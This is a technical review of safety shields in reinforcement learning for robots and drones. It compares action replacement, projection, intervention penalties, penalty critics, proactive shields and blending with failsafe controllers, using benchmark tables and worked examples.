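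The intervention penalty can be constant or grow with the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got the best results by penalizing the squared size. This penalty depends on the correction method as well as the proposed action. For a proposed action of +1.5, the squared correction is 2.25 under projection and 12.25 under failsafe replacement, so a penalty weight tuned for one method may not suit the other.

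Researchers have not settled on one of these options. *FAITH* (2026) trains PPO behind a filter with no safety term in the task reward, which is close to naive recording. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also uses PPO but adds a separate training term that pulls proposed actions towards the filtered ones. Both filters are learned and have no hard guarantee.

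### A benchmark of the three methods

In a benchmark published in 2023, Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks. The tasks were to keep a pendulum upright (two state variables, one action) and to hold a quadrotor at a fixed point in a vertical plane despite random disturbances (six state variables, two actions). They used three off-policy algorithms, TD3, SAC and DQN, and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds. All the shields used the same precomputed safe set, so the differences came from how they changed the actions.

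No shielded agent violated the constraint, as expected from the theory. Without a shield, the fully trained quadrotor policies from continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94% to 96%.

On the pendulum, nearly all combinations learned the task and ended with almost no corrections. The clearest exception was PPO with action projection, trained on the executed actions. After training, the shield still corrected 76% of the continuous policy's steps.

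The differences were larger for the quadrotor. The table gives the average reward of the finished policies for random replacement and projection, where values closer to zero are better. The last row averages the five variants.

| Algorithm | Replacement, naive | Replacement, penalty | Replacement, safe action | Projection, naive | Projection, penalty | Projection, safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
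| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Average | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.27 |

Random replacement did better than projection on average, and both had their best average with the penalty. With naive recording, the shield corrected about 8% of steps under random replacement and about 37% under projection. Projection did poorly here partly because of action aliasing, in which many unsafe proposals map to the same safe action.

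Some individual results differ from the averages. With continuous PPO and naive recording, projection did better than random replacement. The penalty slightly reduced the reward for TD3 and DQN with random replacement. Some differences are also small compared with the spread between runs. For discrete PPO, for example, the values −0.13 and −0.11 had standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.10.

Recording executed actions made PPO perform worse than naive recording in all four comparisons, and much worse for discrete PPO. For off-policy algorithms, it made little difference with action replacement and helped slightly with action projection. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and recording executed actions only for off-policy algorithms.

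The advantage of replacement also depends on the type of replacement. With naive recording, failsafe replacement averaged about −0.23 on the quadrotor, hardly better than projection. With the penalty, it improved to about −0.19. Krasowski and colleagues still view failsafe replacement with the penalty favorably because it is simple to implement and performed among the best. They advise against projection unless a control barrier function or a predictive controller already exists.

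### How far the ranking carries over

Both tasks reward the agent for staying at a point well inside the safe set, so moving the system away from the boundary also tends to help with the task, which favours replacement. For a robot that has to pick up an object next to a wall, however, each failsafe stop takes it further from its goal. One reason Kochdumper and colleagues give for choosing projection is that a replacement can differ so much from the proposed action that the agent may never complete its task.

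The small number of action variables is another limit. A random safe action is often fairly close to a useful one when there are one or two variables, but rarely when there are many, and shields that find safe actions by trial may then find none. Krasowski and colleagues think their results probably transfer to complex machines, because engineers often verify these with simpler models of few dimensions. That is a good argument for the safety check but a less convincing one for learning, because the policy still has to control the full machine.

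Other evidence on the choice is mixed. According to the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found that failsafe replacement did better than random replacement in managing an energy system. Fisac and colleagues (2019) argued that under real-world uncertainty, moving as far as possible from the unsafe set is better than projecting the action.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares failsafe replacement with projection using a control barrier function, training SAC with each on four simulated tasks with five seeds per task. On a four-legged robot crossing uneven ground, replacement had a return of 1,881 with 0.2 violations on average, while projection had a return of 13 with 17,502 violations. Replacement also had the higher return in regulating blood glucose. Projection had the higher return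 in balancing a pole on a cart (448 against 385) and in flying a quadrotor to a goal (132 against 18), but with far more violations in both tasks.

These numbers are weak evidence about projection in general. Cao and colleagues report that their quadratic program often had no solution near the boundary and that they did not tune it fully. Their barrier functions are the distances to the limits, such as the cart's distance from the end of its track. The cart's current speed determines how fast that distance changes, and the force on the cart affects the distance only later, by changing the speed. The constraint on the distance's rate of change therefore does not contain the force, and no force can satisfy it once the cart is moving too fast. The function for the robot and the wall avoids this problem by including the braking distance.

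A second experiment by Cao and colleagues tests the role of the task more directly. They used failsafe replacement on the cart and pole, with a failsafe controller that always steers the cart to the centre of the track. The policy's target was either the centre or a point 0.1 or 0.2 m away. With the off-centre targets, the intervention rate stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. At the same time, the critic's error rose sharply and task performance suffered. Their own method, which gradually blends the policy's action with the failsafe action as the safety margin shrinks, worked for all three targets.

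## Why does projection weaken the learning signal, and what repairs it?

When the robot is 2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, projection changes a proposed acceleration of either +0.5 or +1.5 m/s² to 0. The robot ends up in the same place at the same speed and earns the same reward either way, so the learner gets no signal that +0.5 m/s² was much closer to being safe.

This is harmless if 0 is the best safe action. But suppose gentle braking, at −1, would be better. A policy that proposes +1.5 and tries small variations, such as +1.4 or +1.6, gets the same result each time, so it receives no signal to move towards −1.

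### Which unsafe actions look alike

Markgraf and colleagues call this effect action aliasing. For the wheeled robot that must not accelerate towards a wall, we can write each action as a pair, with the acceleration towards the wall first and the acceleration along it second. Projection turns both (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1) into (0, 1), but it turns (1.5, 0.3) into (0, 0.3), so the learner can still compare accelerations along the wall and loses information only at right angles to the boundary of the safe action set. In a corner between two walls, the learner loses more, because every action that accelerates towards both walls becomes (0, 0).

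The normal cone describes exactly which actions coincide. At a boundary action p of a convex safe action set, it contains every direction that leads straight away from the set. In symbols, with A_φ(s) for the safe action set in state s:

N(p) = { n : n · (a − p) ≤ 0 for every a in A_φ(s) }

The condition means that n makes an angle of at least 90° with every direction from p into the set. Projection sends every unsafe action p + ζn, with n in N(p) and ζ > 0, to p. Beside a single straight wall the cone is one ray, and in the corner it is a whole quadrant. Because all these actions lead to the same next state and reward, they also have the same expected return Q, the quantity that a critic estimates:

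Q(s, p + ζn) = Q(s, p)

Random replacement also treats +0.5 and +1.5 alike. But if the task rewards speed, a random safe acceleration is worse on average than 0, so the policy gains by proposing 0 itself. With projection, the policy gets 0 whatever positive acceleration it proposes, so it gains nothing by learning to propose 0.

### The shield as part of the environment

How much aliasing harms learning depends on where the algorithm places the shield. The simpler option, used in naive recording, treats the shield as part of the environment, so the critic learns the return that follows each proposed action.

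The problem is easiest to see with a deterministic policy, which outputs one action in each state. The algorithm TD3 trains such a policy by following the slope of the critic. If the estimated return rises as the acceleration falls, the update lowers the acceleration. With θ for the weights of the policy network, the update direction is:

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q(s, a) ]

The first factor is how the weights affect the action, and the second is how the action affects the estimated return. A perfect critic would give every acceleration from 0 upwards the same value, so its slope there would be zero and the policy would stay at +1.5.

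Markgraf and colleagues illustrated this with a single state of a quadrotor task. They trained a critic for that state and then updated the action 50 times. Without a shield, the action moved to the best safe action. With the shield in the environment, it settled outside the safe action set, and projecting it back onto the set did not give the best safe action.

A neural network critic rarely reproduces a sharp bend followed by a perfectly flat region, so some slope often remains outside the safe action set. This slope can help learning, but whether it points in a useful direction depends on the data and on chance.

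### The shield as part of the policy

The other choice is to make the shield the last layer of the policy network. The critic then learns only the values of executed actions, so it has no flat region to learn, but training must differentiate through the projection. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a layer that projects the network's output onto a convex set and passes gradients back through the projection.

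Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived the correct gradient for this arrangement:

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ π(s) · M(s) · ∇ã Q(s, ã) ]

The new factor M is the Jacobian of the shield, a matrix that describes how the executed action ã responds to small changes in the proposed one. If the shield leaves the action alone, M is the identity matrix and has no effect. If the action runs into straight constraints, M = TTᵀ, where the columns of T are perpendicular unit vectors along which the action can move without crossing those constraints. (Curved constraints add a correction for the curvature.)

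For the wheeled robot beside the wall, T is the single direction along the wall. If the critic's slope is (3, 2), M turns it into (0, 2). The matrix has lost rank, meaning it erases at least one direction. In the corner it erases both, and the policy receives no signal. The robot heading for the wall has a single acceleration, so M is a single number, 1 for proposals below 0 and 0 for proposals above 0. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes the same risk for its own safety layer, where the gradient can vanish if the filtered output does not change with the proposal.

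The zero is correct, because changing +1.5 to +1.4 has no effect on the robot. Gros and colleagues show that leaving M out generally gives a biased gradient. But the correct gradient describes only small changes, and getting from +1.5 to −1 takes a large one.

They also treat stochastic policies, which draw their actions at random. Projection piles up part of the probability on the boundary, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues prove that the algorithm can avoid this by using the probability of the proposed action together with the advantage of the executed one, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average:

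∇θ J = E[ ∇θ log π(a | s) · Advantage(s, ã) ]

This is the theoretical reason for storing the proposed action in on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

Projection causes a different problem in Q-learning, which has no separate policy and picks the action with the highest estimated value. If that action is unsafe, projection replaces it with the closest safe action, which may not be the best safe one. A robot that must not accelerate towards a wall might do best to accelerate harder along it, but projection leaves its acceleration along the wall unchanged. Gros and colleagues recommend searching the safe action set for the action with the highest estimated value instead of projecting afterwards.

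### Equal optimum, different learning

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both designs. Any policy behind a shield behaves like some safe policy. Conversely, any safe policy behaves the same behind the shield, because projection leaves safe actions unchanged. Aliasing therefore does not lower the best achievable return, though it makes that return harder to reach in training.

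For one group of algorithms, the two designs do not differ even during learning. A2C, an on-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy, has a critic V(s) that estimates the value of states rather than of actions. It judges an action by sums of terms such as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which contain only the reward and the two states. None of these depends on whether the shield counts as part of the policy or of the environment. If both versions start with the same weights and receive the same data, every update is identical. The proof covers algorithms that follow the basic policy gradient directly, and Markgraf and colleagues left out PPO and SAC because both modify it.

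A stochastic policy learns by comparing the outcomes of the actions it draws, so it does not need a slope. If it sometimes draws −1 and sometimes +1.5, it can learn that −1 is better. But if nearly all its draws are positive, nearly all have the same outcome. That leaves little to compare, so aliasing can stall a stochastic policy too.

### Three repairs

The usual repair with the shield in the environment is an intervention penalty on the squared size of the correction:

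penalty = w ‖a − ã‖²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. For the robot, the penalty is 0.25w for a proposal of +0.5 and 2.25w for +1.5, so the learner can now tell the two apart. The slope now leads back towards the safe action set and is steeper the further away the proposal is. A constant penalty would not create this slope, since it would be the same for +0.5 and +1.5.

In theory, the penalty doesn't change the best achievable return, because the best safe policy can propose safe actions itself and avoid the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make a similar argument, but add that in practice the penalty's weight affects the policy's behaviour, and the policy is not guaranteed to propose only safe actions. A policy that explores at random near the safety boundary is penalised even when its average proposal is safe, so a large weight can make it too cautious.

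When the shield is part of the policy, adding the penalty to the reward does not solve the problem, because the critic evaluates executed actions and M still removes the component of the critic's gradient perpendicular to the boundary. The correction signal has to reach the policy by a path that bypasses the shield.

A per-sample loss provides such a path by adding w‖a − ã‖² directly to the quantity that the policy update minimises, separately for each state in the batch. This pulls +1.5 towards 0, but the pull weakens as the distance shrinks. If each update halves the distance, the proposals go 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on, approaching 0 without passing it. The critic would be able to guide the action on to −1 only inside the safe action set, where M becomes the identity, so in this idealised picture the proposal stops at the boundary.

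Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic instead, a second critic that estimates the total of all future penalties. It evaluates proposed actions, and its training target is:

w ‖a − ã‖² + γ Q_pen(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's proposal in it. The policy update follows the task critic through the shield as before and subtracts the slope of the penalty critic, which bypasses the shield:

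∇θ J = E[ ∇θ π(s) · M(s) · ∇ã Q(s, ã) ] − E[ ∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q_pen(s, a) ]

The penalty critic can move an action into the interior of the safe set because it includes future penalties. Suppose the policy will propose 0 at the next step. If the robot keeps its speed now, only full braking at −2 will be safe at that step, and the penalty will be 4w. If it brakes at −1 now, the limit at the next step will be −0.39 and the penalty only about 0.15w. If it brakes at −2 now, there will be no penalty. Future penalties fall as the current action moves away from the boundary, so the penalty critic still has a slope at the boundary, where the per-sample loss has none. A penalty in the reward has the same effect because the ordinary critic then includes future penalties in its estimates.

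### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested the designs and repairs on four simulated tasks. Two involve balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, where safe states are also good ones. In the third, a robot takes the shortest path to a goal past obstacles, so its best actions often lie on the boundary. In the fourth, an energy management system runs a building's battery and heat pump, trading off electricity costs against a comfortable temperature. They trained TD3 and A2C seven times in each configuration, with repair weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and tested each trained policy on ten random seeds.

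The table gives the average returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each repair, it shows the return with the best of the four weights.

| Task | Shield in environment | With reward penalty | Shield in policy | With per-sample loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
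| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, placing the shield in the policy was clearly worse than placing it in the environment on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. This fits the theory, since the Jacobian erases the signal regardless of the critic's accuracy, while the flat region in the environment version appears only when the critic is accurate.

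With the shield in the policy, both repairs improved the return on every task. The penalty critic did better on the balancing and energy tasks, where good actions lie inside the safe action set. The per-sample loss did better in navigation, where stopping at the boundary is an advantage. In statistical tests by Markgraf and colleagues, at least one repair on each task matched or beat the version with the shield in the environment and a reward penalty.

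Choosing the best weight after seeing the results makes the repairs look better than they are, and the results varied a lot between runs. On the quadrotor, for instance, returns with the reward penalty had a standard deviation of about 12 at the best weight, so the reward penalty's small lead over the penalty critic is weak evidence that it works better.

The reward penalty did not help on the pendulum, because TD3 with the shield in the environment already needed almost no corrections. The penalty only lowered the return, to −45.5 at a weight of 2. The return was much less sensitive to the weight of the per-sample loss, staying between −8.1 and −8.8 for all four weights.

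With A2C, the two unrepaired designs had identical returns on all four tasks, as the theory predicts. On the pendulum both had a return of −177, so aliasing harmed the stochastic policy far more than it harmed TD3. The reward penalty raised the return to −24.6 at its best weight but only to −156 at a weight of 2. A per-sample loss on the policy's average action raised it to about −7 to −8 at every weight. In navigation, however, unrepaired A2C had a return of −19.5, better than any version of TD3, and all the repairs made it worse.

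Differentiating through the shield also slows training. With TD3, putting the shield in the policy rather than the environment made training take about 3.6 times as long in navigation, where the safe action set has a simple form, and about 12 times as long on the quadrotor and energy tasks. The reward penalty added no measurable time. Markgraf and colleagues therefore consider the plain environment version a strong starting point, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find, and reserve the repaired policy version for cases where its better performance justifies the extra computation.

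### When the critic goes completely flat

In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, TD3 showed no convergence problems when the shield was part of the environment. Kushwaha and Biron found that this design can also fail completely. They trained SAC, an off-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy, behind their Koopman filter on two cart-pole tasks, balancing and path following, with five runs on each. Four of the ten runs never learned, and their returns stayed between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136.

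Kushwaha and Biron traced one stalled run to a critic that gave nearly the same value to every action. The filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. Because the critic was flat even where actions still had different effects, the policy received no useful gradient anywhere. They suggest that this happens when the filter maps much of the action range to the same action early in training.

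They then added a squared penalty, measured relative to half the width of the action range, with w = 0.3. All four stalled runs recovered, with returns between 134 and 137 and no violations, and the healthy runs performed as well as before. At w = 1, one run recovered only partially. Ten runs is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the same runs that had stalled recovered and the critic had been measured to be flat.

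In all of these runs, the critic learned the values of proposed actions. Kushwaha and Biron also tried training a critic on executed actions, so it had no data on unsafe proposals. Even with the penalty, one of the ten runs stalled, with a return of 31 and violations in 92% of its episodes. Training was also about six times slower, because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem for every action in the critic's targets. The two critics performed about equally well on the six other tasks, which involved quadrotors and walking and running robots.

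This result differs somewhat from the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, where recording executed actions slightly helped off-policy algorithms with projection. Both findings are compatible with the idea that recording executed actions is a reasonable choice on most tasks but occasionally fails badly. An average over runs can hide such a failure, as on the path-following task, where the version with executed actions still averaged 115.

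### Softening the projection during training

A newer repair changes the projection, but only for training. *SAGE* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) uses an exact projection to choose the executed action and a soft one to shape the policy's proposals. The soft projection can violate a constraint, but it incurs a penalty weighted by a coefficient κ. For the robot, it turns a proposal a > 0 into a/(1 + κ). With κ = 4, +1.5 becomes 0.3 and +0.5 becomes 0.1, so the two remain distinct and the slope shrinks to a fifth instead of to zero. The exact projection still prevents the robot from accelerating. *SAGE* adjusts κ during training to bring the soft projection closer to the constraints, which also weakens the slope.

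Li and colleagues tested this on three simulated carriers moving a shared load through nine courses with gates and corridors. An ordinary filter based on control barrier functions reduced collisions by 98.5% but also lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%. Adding the soft projection raised success to about 68% and shrank the corrections by 85%. The smaller corrections are good evidence that the policies had learned to respect the constraints better. The higher success rate is harder to interpret, because changing only how the carriers' separate policies coordinate their updates, without the soft projection, raised success to about 67%. With both changes, the success rate was 71%.

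## How can failsafe interventions be made rarer?

The penalties and losses in the last section train a policy to propose fewer unsafe actions. To reduce failsafe interventions in particular, engineers can change the policy's proposals or make the shield act earlier and more gently.

An intervention count is hard to interpret without the return, because a policy can avoid interventions by giving up part of the task. We can call such a policy timid. For example, a robot that stands still 2 m from a wall never needs its failsafe controller, but it makes no progress on its task.

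### Checking the whole action

Many shields interfere as little as possible. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a shield does nothing until the agent is about to take an unsafe action, and that the late correction can harm performance.

For example, suppose the robot is again 2 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s, and its policy picks an acceleration every half second. This time the shield checks every 0.1 s whether the robot could still stop after one more short step. The policy proposes +1.5 m/s². The first two checks pass, so the robot speeds up to 2.3 m/s. The third check fails, and the failsafe controller brakes at full strength for the remaining 0.3 s, slowing the robot to 1.7 m/s. The robot stays safe, but its motion is jerky.

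The shield could have predicted this before the robot moved. After accelerating at +1.5 m/s² for half a second, the robot would be 0.81 m from the wall and moving at 2.75 m/s, and it would need 1.89 m to stop.

Thumm and colleagues add this prediction to their shield. The shield already checks one short step of the intended movement followed by a complete stop. The added check covers the whole action followed by a complete stop, and it runs once, before the action begins. If the robot could touch an obstacle anywhere along this longer path, a proactive method changes the action immediately.

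The longer check is stricter. If an action lasts 200 ms and a person can move at 2 m/s, the check must allow for the person coming 40 cm closer during the action alone. The person usually doesn't move towards the robot at top speed, so the longer check rejects some actions that would have passed every short check.

### Proactive replacement and proactive projection

Proactive replacement draws up to M alternative actions at random from the whole action range and executes the first that passes the long check. If none passes, the robot executes a neutral action chosen for the task, such as zero. The robot arm's actions are changes in position, so zero keeps it still.

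Proactive projection looks for a point close to where the robot was heading. It works with positions in space, unlike the action projection described earlier, which minimises the distance between two actions. When an action fails the long check, the method does the following:

1. It takes all the space that each obstacle could occupy during the action and the stop, and enlarges it by the robot's radius and a small margin.
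2. It draws a straight line from the robot's current position to the point where the action and the stop would end.
3. It finds the longest stretch of this line, starting at the robot, that is free of the enlarged obstacles.
4. It plans a movement that comes to rest near the end of that stretch, and checks it.
5. If the check fails, it shortens the stretch and tries again, up to M times. After that it uses the neutral action.

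In the example of the robot and the wall, the proposed action and the stop would together cover 3.08 m, but only the first 2 m, or 65% of the line, are free. If we ignore the robot's size and the margin, the robot can end at 2 m without lurching by keeping its speed for half a second (an acceleration of 0) and then braking to a full stop.

When the robot is already inside an enlarged obstacle, for instance because a person has walked up to it, the method steers the robot towards the nearest point outside.

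Neither method has to be reliable for the system to be safe, because the original shield still checks every short step and always has a verified failsafe trajectory ready. If the random search finds nothing, or the planned movement turns out to be unsafe, the result is an ordinary failsafe intervention rather than a collision. Thumm and colleagues can therefore use quick approximations, such as a straight line, that would be unacceptable in the shield.

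### Results in Safety Gym and on a robot arm

Thumm and colleagues tested both methods with PPO in Safety Gym, using a small mobile robot controlled through its turn rate and forward acceleration. The robot had to get past hazards to reach a goal or press the right button among moving obstacles, and each task had two difficulty levels. They trained for 2 million steps with ten random seeds.

Proactive projection cut failsafe interventions sharply in all four environments, but its return was slightly lower than with the shield alone. Proactive replacement helped less, because it often found no action that passed the check. For example, if 5% of all actions are safe and the method tries ten, all ten fail about 60% of the time.

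The second task was the robot arm beside a moving person, with 1 million training steps and five seeds. Both proactive methods reduced failsafe interventions from 2.5% of the agent's steps to about 0.25%, or from ten per episode to one. Projection slightly reduced the reward, but replacement did not.

Replacement may have worked better here because the neutral action was a safer fallback. An arm that stays put is usually safe, whereas a mobile robot with zero acceleration keeps moving. Projection was also limited on the arm, because Thumm and colleagues applied it only to the arm's end point to reduce computing time. Neither method added much computing time overall, although replacement was occasionally slow when it tried all its samples without success.

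They also ran the trained policies on a real six-joint Schunk arm. With the shield alone, the arm completed its task consistently. With either proactive method, it moved away from the space the person could reach, and it moved more smoothly and with fewer interventions. The evidence is a video demonstration without counts, so it only loosely supports the simulation results.

The high returns rule out excessive caution as the main reason failsafe interventions became rarer, but they do not show that the policy itself became safer. The experiments counted these interventions, but not how often a proactive method changed an action first. The policy could therefore have kept proposing dangerous movements throughout training while the proactive method corrected nearly all of them. A person standing next to the arm would still benefit, because the arm would brake abruptly less often.

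### Corrections and takeovers

Thumm and colleagues count only failsafe takeovers, whereas the quadrotor benchmark described earlier counts every altered action. This difference could explain why their results seem to contradict the benchmark, in which the shield corrected about 37% of steps under projection and only 8% under random replacement. Proactive projection could alter a third of all actions and still result in almost no failsafe takeovers.

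The replacement methods also differ. In the benchmark, the shield could always draw a replacement from the exact set of safe actions, whereas proactive replacement has to find a safe action by trial.

The number of interventions depends heavily on how an intervention is defined, as the example of the robot and the wall shows. After projection has changed +1.5 to 0, the robot is 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and full braking is the only safe action left. If the policy proposes +1.5 again, projection changes it to −2. The robot brakes as hard as it would under the failsafe controller, but the number of interventions stays at zero because only takeovers by the failsafe controller count. The number of takeovers is therefore a good measure of comfort and wear only if the failsafe controller's motions are much harsher than ordinary ones, as they usually are on a robot arm.

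### Fixed penalties and constrained reinforcement learning

Both alternatives that Thumm and colleagues tried leave the shield unchanged and give the policy a reason to avoid it. The simpler one subtracts a fixed amount from the reward at every failsafe intervention. In one of the button tasks, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference to the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, which they describe as only slightly too high, the agent learned to put avoiding the shield ahead of everything else, and its performance collapsed.

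The other alternative is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent has to keep the number of failsafe interventions per episode below a limit. Thumm and colleagues used the Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues and kept the shield in place throughout.

In Safety Gym, the constrained agent had a lower return than the agent with proactive projection. On the robot arm, it never found a policy that performed well with few interventions, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. Thumm and colleagues attribute this to the task's greater complexity.

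Constrained learning did greatly reduce the number of wrong buttons pressed, which the shield did not prevent. The paper concludes that constrained learning suits rules that are not critical for safety and would be hard to enforce with a shield.

### Training a quadrotor with its filter

When engineers train a policy without a shield and add one later, the policy can keep moving the machine toward a constraint while the shield keeps moving it back. The machine then shakes or swerves, which control engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues investigated whether training with the shield reduces chattering.

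They used a predictive filter as the shield and combined three changes to training. The filter corrects actions during training, the reward penalizes the squared size of each correction, and episodes start only in states from which the filter can find a safe path.

In simulation, a Crazyflie quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The allowed space was 5% smaller than the figure, so a policy that tracked it perfectly would break the constraint on every lap. The table shows results for PPO, averaged over five training runs. The maximum return is 250. The rate of change measures how abruptly the motor commands vary, so a lower value means less chattering.

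| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change with filter | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
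| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The clearest benefit is in the last column. A few violations remained because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it had no solution within them.

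The rest of the table helps to distinguish safer policies from timid ones. At a weight of 0.1, the flight was smoother than with ordinary training, but the policy was useless without its filter. It had learned to rely on the corrections, which made it neither safe nor timid. At a weight of 10, the chattering fell further, by more than half, and the return was the same with and without the filter. The policy had apparently learned to fly nearly as the filter required, although it still sometimes broke the constraints without the filter.

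Raising the weight from 10 to 100 made the flight only a little smoother and lowered the return by 4%. This suggests that the agent was starting to become too cautious, but the evidence is weak because the returns had standard deviations of about 14.

Training with a penalty for violations but no filter did surprisingly well when the filter was added afterwards. With a penalty of 0.1, the return was within 2% of the best. But the drone broke a constraint at two thirds of its training steps, which would be unacceptable on real hardware.

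Training with the filter took about five times as long per step, but the policies needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200. Needing fewer steps matters more when each step is a real flight.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then tested policies trained in simulation on a real Crazyflie, flying each policy five times. The maximum possible return in these flights was 375. Ordinary training gave a return of 264 and a rate of change of 237. With all three changes and a weight of 1, the return rose to 316 and the rate of change fell to 200. Raising the weight to 10 lowered the rate of change to 154, but also the return to 306. The violation penalty of 1 was again competitive, with a return of 312 and the smoothest flight, at a rate of change of 144.

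The real flights also had a weaker guarantee. The drone model's largest error was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, the filter allowed only for errors up to 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. Larger errors could in principle have taken the drone outside its limits.

None of these figures is a count of interventions. A drone that needs many tiny corrections can have a lower rate of change than one that needs a few large ones.

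### Anticipation losses

An anticipation loss works like the per-sample loss described earlier and pulls the policy directly towards the filtered action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, PPO minimises this extra term:

loss = 0.01 · ‖μ(s) − ã‖²

Here μ(s) is the policy's average action in state s, and ã is the action after filtering. The term trains the policy to imitate the filter, so if the filter is too cautious, the policy becomes too cautious as well.

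The filter uses a learned critic, a network that estimates a four-legged robot's chance of staying upright for the next H steps. If a proposed action would lower this estimate too much, the filter changes the action. In simulation with random pushes and noisy actions, the robot succeeded more often with this filter than with plain PPO or a filter based on a learned barrier function.

How often the filter intervened depended on H, the number of steps it looked ahead. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best overall. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and became too pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions. This made the filter, not the policy, too cautious. The filter intervened more often, the return fell, and in some conditions the robot succeeded less often.

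Warning earlier involved a similar trade-off. On flat ground, the critic predicted falls about 30 steps ahead, compared with 12 for a predictor modelled on SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoid robots. But it also raised more false alarms, in 7.4% of cases compared with 1.6%.

It is unclear how much the anticipation loss itself contributed, because the experiments compare whole systems and do not include a version without the loss. They also report success and return but not the number of interventions, so they don't test the claim that the loss makes interventions rarer. The claim is plausible, since similar losses shrink corrections elsewhere.

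### Blending with a fallback

An ordinary shield switches abruptly from the policy to the failsafe controller. The method of Cao and colleagues, called AutoSafe, mixes the two actions gradually:

executed action = (1 − λ) · policy's action + λ · failsafe action

The weight λ depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at the boundary:

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

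The policy has full control at m = 1, and the failsafe controller has full control at m = 0. The number p determines how late the failsafe controller intervenes. Training adjusts p between 1 and 25, depending on the state.

Suppose the policy of the robot near the wall proposes +1.5, the failsafe action is −2 and p is 5. At half the margin, λ is 0.08 and the robot accelerates at about +1.2. At a tenth of the margin, λ is 0.60 and the robot brakes gently at about −0.6. As long as λ is below 1, different proposals still lead to different actions, so the learner keeps the signal that action aliasing would erase. Blending also reduces random variation in the policy's actions near the boundary, where exploration is most dangerous.

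A hard switch guarantees safety by giving the failsafe controller full control once the margin is used up. The blended action itself has no safety proof.

Cao and colleagues varied the threshold for this switch. At 0, the switch happens at the edge of the largest region in which the failsafe controller is designed to keep the system safe, while at 1 the failsafe controller is always in charge. The table shows average return and violations over five seeds on the two hardest tasks.

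| Threshold | Quadrotor: return | Quadrotor: violations | Four-legged robot: return | Four-legged robot: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498 | 1.0 | 3,485 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 564 | 0.2 | 2,550 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 694 | 0 | 1,479 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1,417 | 0 |

On the quadrotor, switching earlier improved both safety and performance up to a threshold of 0.5. On the four-legged robot, every increase in the threshold reduced the return, and at 0.75 the robot performed hardly better than with the failsafe controller alone.

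The failsafe controller did not prevent all violations at low thresholds. It comes from a simplified linear model of each machine, so its guarantee is imperfect.

In their main comparison, Cao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for these two robots. On the quadrotor, blending did far better than the abrupt switching described earlier (741 against 18). On the four-legged robot, the difference (2,015 against 1,881) was small given standard deviations of 758 and 462.

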